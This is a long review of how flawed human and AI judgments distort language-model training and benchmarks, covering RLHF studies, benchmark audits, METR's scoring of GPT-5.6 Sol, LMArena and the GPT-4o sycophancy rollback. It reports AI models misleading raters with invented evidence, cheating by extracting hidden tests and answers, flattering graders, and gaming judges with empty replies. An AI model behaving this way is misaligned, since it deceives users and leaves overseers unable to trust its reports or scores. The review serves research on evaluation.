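In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the outputs of two models before and after PPO training. In one task, Llama-2-7B answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. In the other task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs.

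The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and ten students who knew Python. The readers could consult the story but had three minutes per question, too little time to read all of it carefully. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and none of them saw the same question twice.

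For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

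| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from harder questions. In the second row, the raters ended up less accurate than random guessing. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' simple tests.

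Wen and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. They also tried to detect this behaviour with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model trained to write flawed code in response to a secret trigger, but it did no better than chance at detecting misleading behaviour learned through RLHF.

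### A dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the original study's code and argue that the training was far from standard. The software cut stories to under 500 tokens before giving them to the model. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

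Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose but accuracy did not. Their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both the model and the general reward model the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn. Either the newer model or the reasoning step seems to have removed the decline, but they did not test those two changes separately.

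In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team replies that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices and that a developer would normally regard them as bugs.

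The critique mainly changes how to interpret the human results. People did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained. But in the reading task the model usually couldn't have found the right answer, so the experiment shows what happens when persuasion is almost the only way to earn a reward. Some rating work comes close to this, such as judging medical answers in five minutes without medical knowledge. A chatbot that has access to the relevant document is not usually in this position.

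Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their model was right 72% of the time, but it could still be unusually convincing when it was wrong, which nobody measured. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment supports the claim. Their replication used a 2024 model, and newer models may behave differently.

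### Helping raters find mistakes

Better tools can help raters distinguish correct answers from ones that only look correct. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to point out errors in code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that the errors were known in advance. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the team used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder whose name began the same way would also pass. CriticGPT identified the security flaw and suggested a safer check.

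CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

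The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and 24% of the time they found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating dropped by a similar amount only 6% of the time. This comparison may overstate the critic's benefit, because the critic had selected the suspicious answers and its comments could have swayed the reviewers. Still, the results suggest that answers a single rater considers flawless often contain serious mistakes.

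McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the improved labels because the comparison would have been too expensive. They assume that better labels would produce a better model, but warn that critic models could introduce consistent biases of their own. The same could happen when many raters consult the same chatbot.

### Replacing human labels

AI feedback goes further by having a model make the comparison. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used human comparisons for helpfulness but none for harmlessness. They wrote around ten principles and gave a helpful chatbot prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. They then told the chatbot to criticise its answer under one of the principles and rewrite it. After fine-tuning a model on the rewritten answers, they had a model choose the better of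 two replies according to a principle. They combined these choices with the human helpfulness comparisons to train the reward model for the final reinforcement-learning stage.

A problem with human labels partly motivated the new method. Crowdworkers on Anthropic's earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting chatbot sometimes kept dodging questions for the rest of a conversation. The new method was meant to make the chatbot explain its objections instead.

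In crowdworkers' comparisons of models with 52 billion parameters, the new models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the people whose labels trained the older models were free to reward evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer standard rather than a better source of labels.

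Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. They used existing pairs of replies and trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on choices by PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model. Each reward model then guided the training of a smaller PaLM 2 model. People judged the results:

| Measure | Before RL | Human labels | AI labels |
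|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Human and AI labels were about equally effective for the first two tasks, and the team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. AI labels did better on harmlessness. Both reward models learned from the same pairs, so the labels are the most likely cause of the difference. Anthropic gave the human raters no definition of harm when it collected the data, so the AI judge may have applied a more consistent standard. However, the harmless rate does not penalise needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything would score close to 100%.

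The AI judge's choice could also depend on which reply came first, particularly with smaller judges, so Lee and colleagues had the judge make each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Developers can make this kind of correction only for biases they know about.

Developers now use AI judges for both training and evaluation, as Lambert describes, so a judge's bias could shape a model and also keep the evaluation from detecting the effect. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using people for the final evaluation.

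### A weak supervisor and a strong student

If models eventually do work that no rater can check, developers will have to train them with labels from less capable judges. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human. They trained this small, weaker model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers.

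They measured success as

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and "ceiling" is the strong model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, which included ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% when the two models were close in size. On reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap with real ChatGPT comparison data, and almost never more than 20%.

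The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student will agree with it 70% of the time. A student that agrees 80% of the time must have copied at least a third of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, though larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

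One remedy was to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not work in every setting, and it could be dangerous if the student were confidently wrong.

Training longer sometimes made the student worse. On language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point required knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should reproduce the supervisor exactly, including its errors. More labels can therefore do harm, whereas they help when errors are random. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion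 in theory. It warns against excessive training on weak labels, and its bounds depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is.

### Can models outgrow flawed labels?

Flawed labels may well matter less than they seem to, because a strong model has already learned much in pretraining and labels may only need to show it which task to perform. Scattered mistakes follow no simple rule that the model could learn, while correct answers fit what it already knows. This would explain why the largest student models in Burns and colleagues' experiment copied the fewest errors, and why DPO still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong. In another example, from Chandna and colleagues, the reward model had learned from general votes on chatbot replies, yet training against it raised accuracy on questions about stories to 72%.

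Wen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this argument, but they don't test it fairly, because it assumes that the strong model knows the answer, and in the reading task the model usually lacked the text it needed. Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment is a better test, and on accuracy it supports the optimistic view.

Burns and colleagues trained their student models on labels for a fixed set of examples, without the reinforcement learning used in RLHF. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for whatever the judge accepts, so it can learn mistakes that were absent from the original labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment shows that this happens even when the original labels are perfectly consistent.

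The supervisors' mistakes may also have been unusually hard to copy. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model could represent human behaviour very well, whereas their student models may not have learned to predict a small model's errors. A chatbot trained on enormous amounts of human writing could easily learn that people like agreement or a confident tone. The evidence that models become more accurate than their flawed labels is therefore strong for scattered errors on tasks the model already understands, but weak for biases that many people share. A better test would use human raters, give the model all the information it needs, and measure how many wrong answers people approve before and after reinforcement learning.

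### Which experiments measured safety

Many of these experiments are relevant to safety, but few measured whether the trained model behaved more safely.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Direct measure of safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Share of wrong labels | Win rate according to a model | No |
| *CompassDPO* | Share of wrong labels in safety data | Win rate and successful attacks | Yes |
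| Gao, Schulman and Hilton | Reward model and amount of optimisation | Score from a gold reward model | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Model before and after RLHF | Approval, correctness and rater error | No, but measured whether people were misled |
| McAleese and colleagues | Help for raters | Bugs found and quality of critiques | No, and trained no chatbot on the new labels |
| Bai, Kadavath and colleagues | Source of harmlessness labels | Helpfulness and harmlessness, judged by people | Yes |
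| Lee and colleagues | Human or AI labels | Win rate and harmless replies, judged by people | Yes, for one of three tasks |
| Burns and colleagues | Strength of the supervisor | Accuracy | No |

The three studies that measured safety directly either flipped labels at random or replaced human labels with AI ones. None compared careful and hurried human raters on the same prompts, a comparison developers would need when deciding how much time to give their raters.

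## Audits of evaluation suites

To measure how much a flawed judgment in an evaluation suite distorts a model's score, auditors can correct the task or scoring rule and recalculate the score. Establishing whether a wrong score affected any model's behaviour is much harder, because that depends on how developers used the score.

### Tests that reject working programs

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. Its fix must pass two sets of hidden tests, one that failed before the original fix and one that checks that the rest of the software still works. Programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, not to judge other people's solutions.

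OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers, drawn from a pool of 93 who had passed a qualifying test, independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the bug report was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

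Eighteen months later, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a program that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One such task came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and its tests cover all three even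 though the description covers only one.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. A model that fixed every bug as described, but could not guess the hidden requirements, would therefore score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because three people had checked each one.

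### Why the first review missed them

OpenAI does not explain how unfair tasks got past three developers, but much of it could be because most of the tasks they reviewed were flawed, so that many got through even a strict review. Suppose 1,250 of the 1,699 tasks were flawed, and each developer independently noticed a flaw 59% of the time. All three would miss about 7% of the flawed tasks (0.41³), so the review would remove 1,164 of them and approve the other 86, along with 449 sound ones. About 16% of the approved tasks would then be flawed, close to what the audit found. The real numbers must differ, since the developers also rejected some sound tasks.

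The developers' mistakes were probably not independent either. OpenAI says the developers were not necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, though they had time to get to know them. To judge whether a test is too strict, a reviewer has to imagine correct solutions that differ from the original. By 2026, OpenAI had many real attempts by models, including correct fixes that the tests had rejected.

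The flaws also mattered less in 2024. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks, so the 82 flawed ones could explain at most a quarter of its failures. A model scoring 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and the flawed ones could explain as many as 86% of those failures. As models improve, flawed tasks account for a growing share of the failures that remain.

The second problem OpenAI reports is that models had seen some of the answers in training, which no review of the tasks in 2024 could have prevented. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce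 the original fix or specific wording for some tasks. This doesn't show how much memory raised their scores. But a task with a hidden requirement is easier for a model that remembers the answer, so the unfair tests give an advantage to models that have seen the benchmark.

These faults could affect a release decision. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk from acting autonomously. Tests that reject good programs make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. OpenAI names no release that the faulty tests changed, so this effect is inferred. Barber and Denain reported that vendors sell training tasks similar to the benchmark, so the faults could also affect behaviour through reward. A model trained on equally narrow tests would learn to guess what the test's author had in mind, but OpenAI did not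 test this.

### The replacement had the same problem

After the audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, added the benchmark to its public dashboard to monitor capabilities and better ground discussion of AI safety, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken,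 or 34.1%.

The engineers formed an initial view before they could consult the automated analysis, which reduces the risk that they copied it. However, they reviewed only flagged tasks, so neither count includes faults that the filter missed among the other 445. The two reviews also differed on how often the main fault was tests that check too little, which an incomplete program can pass. The engineers put this at 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents at 4.1%.

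The published scores fit this explanation. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that passes every sound task and no broken one scores 72.6%. If 34.1% are broken, as the engineers counted, it scores 65.9%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some broken tasks through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

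Some faults in an evaluation suite lower scores and others raise them, so they can partly cancel out in the total and still rank models wrongly. A model that implements exactly what the description requests loses points on tests that are too strict, while one that searches the project's history for the answer gains points. A developer that used this score to choose between versions could pick the model that searches for answers. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but OpenAI says that it uses evaluation results in decisions about safety and deployment.

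### Wrong answers in a mathematics benchmark

Expert review also missed errors in mathematics, where answers seem less open to dispute. Expert mathematicians checked each problem in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about one problem in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

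Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Tier 4, the hardest group, shrank from 50 problems to 43, and another 12 of the original 50 needed correction.

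The difficulty of the problems probably explains why the mathematicians missed so much. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who follows the author's solution and finds each step plausible may overlook a missing assumption that an independent attempt would expose. Current models can make many independent attempts, and when several reach the same answer but the key differs, the key is worth rechecking. But models can all make the same mistake, so people still had to check what the AI review flagged.

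A wrong answer key usually penalises a model for a correct answer, so the errors mostly lowered scores. They could also distort comparisons between models, because a model that makes the same mistake as the problem's author gains a point. Epoch AI gives one point for a correct answer on FrontierMath and none for a wrong or missing one, so the benchmark also creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. If a developer trained a model on problems with wrong keys, the training would reward wrong answers. Epoch AI reports no such case, and the only observed effect of the errors is on scores.

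### How long a task can a model complete?

Even with a perfect answer key, evaluators must decide which ways of reaching the answer count. This decision had a very large effect on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete with a given probability. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

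P(success) = σ(b · (ln h − ln t))

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b is 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), so a model with a ten-hour horizon would complete a one-hour task 91% of the time and a 40-hour task 20% of the time. These are averages over many tasks. On tasks of about its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

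People's decisions affect h before the model has done anything. For example, METR leaves out failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong user, found in the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for these attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more secure than any single horizon. When METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat.

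### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

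| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are discarded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Long tasks have the most influence on a high time horizon, and the suite contains few of them, so a handful of scoring decisions can move the whole curve.

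Counting cheating as failure measures how reliably the model does the work as specified, but it underestimates the model's ability if the model cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though someone worried about break-ins might also see the exploits as evidence of skill. Discarding attempts that involve cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

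METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Its suite gives reliable measurements only up to about 16 hours, and people have to decide which attempts were cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others, and several reviewers settle the final scores. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The score could influence AI behaviour here through the release decision. METR had to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It concluded that neither was true, but based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, because its own measurement was too uncertain. It is therefore unknown whether the change in the score affected the release. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff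 had to approve the post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

Training may also teach models to cheat if it rewards them for cheating. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, described this risk to IT Brew in an interview about CheatBench, his group's test of how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Differences this large suggest that developers can influence the behaviour, but the benchmark measures finished models, so it cannot show which part of their training caused it.

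### Physicians write the criteria

METR chose tasks that a program can score, which makes models look better than they do under broader standards. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Its November 2026 update added tasks that call for more judgment, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of these designs useful.

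Health advice also calls for judgment. For *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had 262 physicians write rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 acts as the AI judge and decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score for a conversation is

points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

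Suppose a rubric gives ten points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care and five for asking about current medication, and takes off eight for recommending an unsafe dose. A reply that does all three scores 7/15, or 47%. One that only asks about medication scores 5/15, or 33%. The reply with the unsafe dose scores higher because somebody set the penalty for that mistake at eight points. Even at the maximum penalty of ten, the two replies would tie.

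HealthBench compared the decisions of its judge, GPT-4.1, with those of physicians on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 score of about 0.71. This measure averages performance on criteria the reply meets and criteria it doesn't, weighting the two equally. In five of the seven themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did.

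This supports using GPT-4.1 as a substitute for one physician, at least on those criteria. The comparison did not cover criteria that apply to only a single conversation, which make up most of the 48,562. Matching the average physician also doesn't mean much where physicians disagree, as the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did about self-harm. The rubric can also leave out something that matters to the patient, even if the judge is right about every criterion.

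A developer could use HealthBench scores to choose between versions of a model or to support releasing one. Either use would presumably favour replies that cover many rubric points, and could favour long replies over ones a worried person can absorb. HealthBench grades written replies, so a high score is not evidence that patients do better.

### Experts compare finished work

GDPval, another OpenAI suite, still relies mainly on human graders. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model in the first round was Claude Opus 4.1. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, graders rated its work as good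 as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommends privately written tasks and trained reviewers who judge the whole result, although this takes a lot of resources. Such reviewers can accept a good solution that the task's author never imagined, but they don't always agree with each other. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

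Like an ordinary comparison, a verdict on the whole result also doesn't show how the grader weighed different qualities. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as page layout and slide design, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. If a developer chose models by their win rate, GDPval could reward polish, as ordinary preference data can. Patwardhan and colleagues measured the graders' choices but did not train a model on them.

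### When the rubric becomes the reward

Rubrics are now used to train models as well as to evaluate them. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained models on checklists for medical and scientific questions, then tested the medical model on HealthBench. It scored up to roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on an AI judge's overall rating. The checklists gave the judge more specific questions to answer, which probably made the reward more consistent. However, both the training and the test used rubrics and AI judges, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to satisfy judges in ways that don't help patients.

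Other teams have seen models exploit this kind of reward during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that their model quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without improving its answers. Two of the tricks they targeted were the model opening with praise for the user and adding a favourable assessment of its own answer. A judge that reads "this response is thorough and addresses every aspect" may be more likely to give credit for thoroughness and coverage. The researchers studied the answers with suspiciously high rewards, wrote another rubric that penalised these tricks, and used it in later training.

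A rule against one exploit can have side effects. Moonshot AI's report on its Kimi K2 model (2025) describes similar rules, which forbid opening compliments and sentences that explain why an answer is good. The company acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous, partly because they discourage disclaimers and hedging. A rule meant to stop flattery could therefore strengthen the bias against expressing uncertainty that Fein and colleagues found in reward models.

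*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that compare a model's answer with a reference solution. Several judges accepted a reply that consisted only of a colon, or of an opening such as "Thought process:". The researchers discovered this when a training run collapsed and the model began to produce short openings with no solution after them. They then trained a more robust judge on examples of such empty replies. Measuring agreement with human graders on ordinary answers would not have revealed the weakness, because ordinary answers, whether written by people or models, don't look like this.

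While training a model to write mathematical proofs, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax reportedly used an automatic grader that gave near-perfect scores to flawed proofs. According to the podcast *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), which discusses the company's technical report, the team took 30 proofs with an average score of 0.99 out of 1. An independent expert judged only about five (17%) correct and a third outright wrong. The training scores had risen steadily for hundreds of steps. This account is second-hand, and 30 proofs chosen for their high scores cannot show the grader's overall error rate. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so they are the right ones to check.

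In these training runs, the influence came through reward, and the researchers observed its effect on the model. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark audit can provide. But the teams noticed the problem during development and tried to correct it, so the evidence doesn't show how often such habits survive in released models.

Validating an AI judge only once, before training, gives too little protection against overoptimization. Developers can reduce the risk by having experts regularly check the highest-scoring answers from the current run. They can also use a different judge for the final evaluation, which helps only if the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

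### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

LMArena avoids both rubrics and AI judges by relying on its visitors' votes, which they cast without knowing which models wrote the replies. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each reply. On its scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A lead of 17 points means that A should win 52% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. Small differences in voters' preferences can therefore decide the order at the top.

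The ranking depends on who votes and what they ask. LMArena has tried to remove the influence of reply length and formatting by including both in its calculation, much as Movva and colleagues controlled for length. It also publishes separate rankings by type of prompt and by language, and a model's position can differ between them. Pooling the votes can hide a reversal. Suppose, as an invented example, that model A wins 60% of votes against model B on English prompts and 35% on Polish ones. If 80% of the votes are on English prompts, A wins 55% overall and ranks first, and a developer that follows the pooled ranking would give Polish speakers the model they like less. If only 30% are on English prompts, A wins 42.5% and ranks second, even though voters' preferences are the same.

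### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers can also influence their ranking by choosing which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that LMArena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the result they wanted. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

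If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, luck alone would make the highest rating about 10 points too high on average. The researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names to measure the random differences. The two copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, and several other models ranked between them.

The paper's second concern was unequal access to data. Large companies' models appeared in more of the comparisons, so those companies received more of the public's prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of LMArena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a benchmark that uses prompts from the site and an AI judge. This is direct evidence that training on such data can improve a model's performance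 on this kind of test. The researchers did not measure the effect on the live ranking.

LMArena replied that private testing is open to all developers and helps them learn which version people like best. It disputed the paper's simulation of how much a company could gain, because the simulation treated differences between models as luck. It also argued that new votes after release soon remove any advantage from a lucky score. New votes do correct random error, as long as the public version keeps collecting them, but they would only confirm a systematic error such as a taste for flattery. If voters penalise refusals, as Movva and colleagues found, private testing would help a company find the version that refuses least.

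### The Llama 4 version that users did not get

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows that a developer can adapt a model to public votes. Meta advertised a rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on LMArena. According to a note, the rating belonged to an experimental version "optimized for conversationality". Meta released a different version for download. Readers noticed that the experimental version's replies were long, chatty and full of emojis.

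LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version of Maverick was customised to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the version's comparisons and changed its own policy. When the public version of Maverick entered the ranking, it placed around 32nd.

Human votes can shape AI behaviour through public rankings, and part of this effect has been observed. Meta entered a version of its model on LMArena that had a distinctive style and that Meta described as optimised for conversation. Voters ranked it far above the ordinary version. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from style, or whether Meta used LMArena's votes in training. People who downloaded the model didn't get this style because Meta released a different version, so the advertised score described a model they could not use.

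## The record of deployed systems

In April 2025, LMArena voters rated a chatty version of Llama 4 highly, but Meta never released that version to the public. The same month, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that its test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

The fullest record is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides praising users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took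 about 24 hours.

### User approval as a reward

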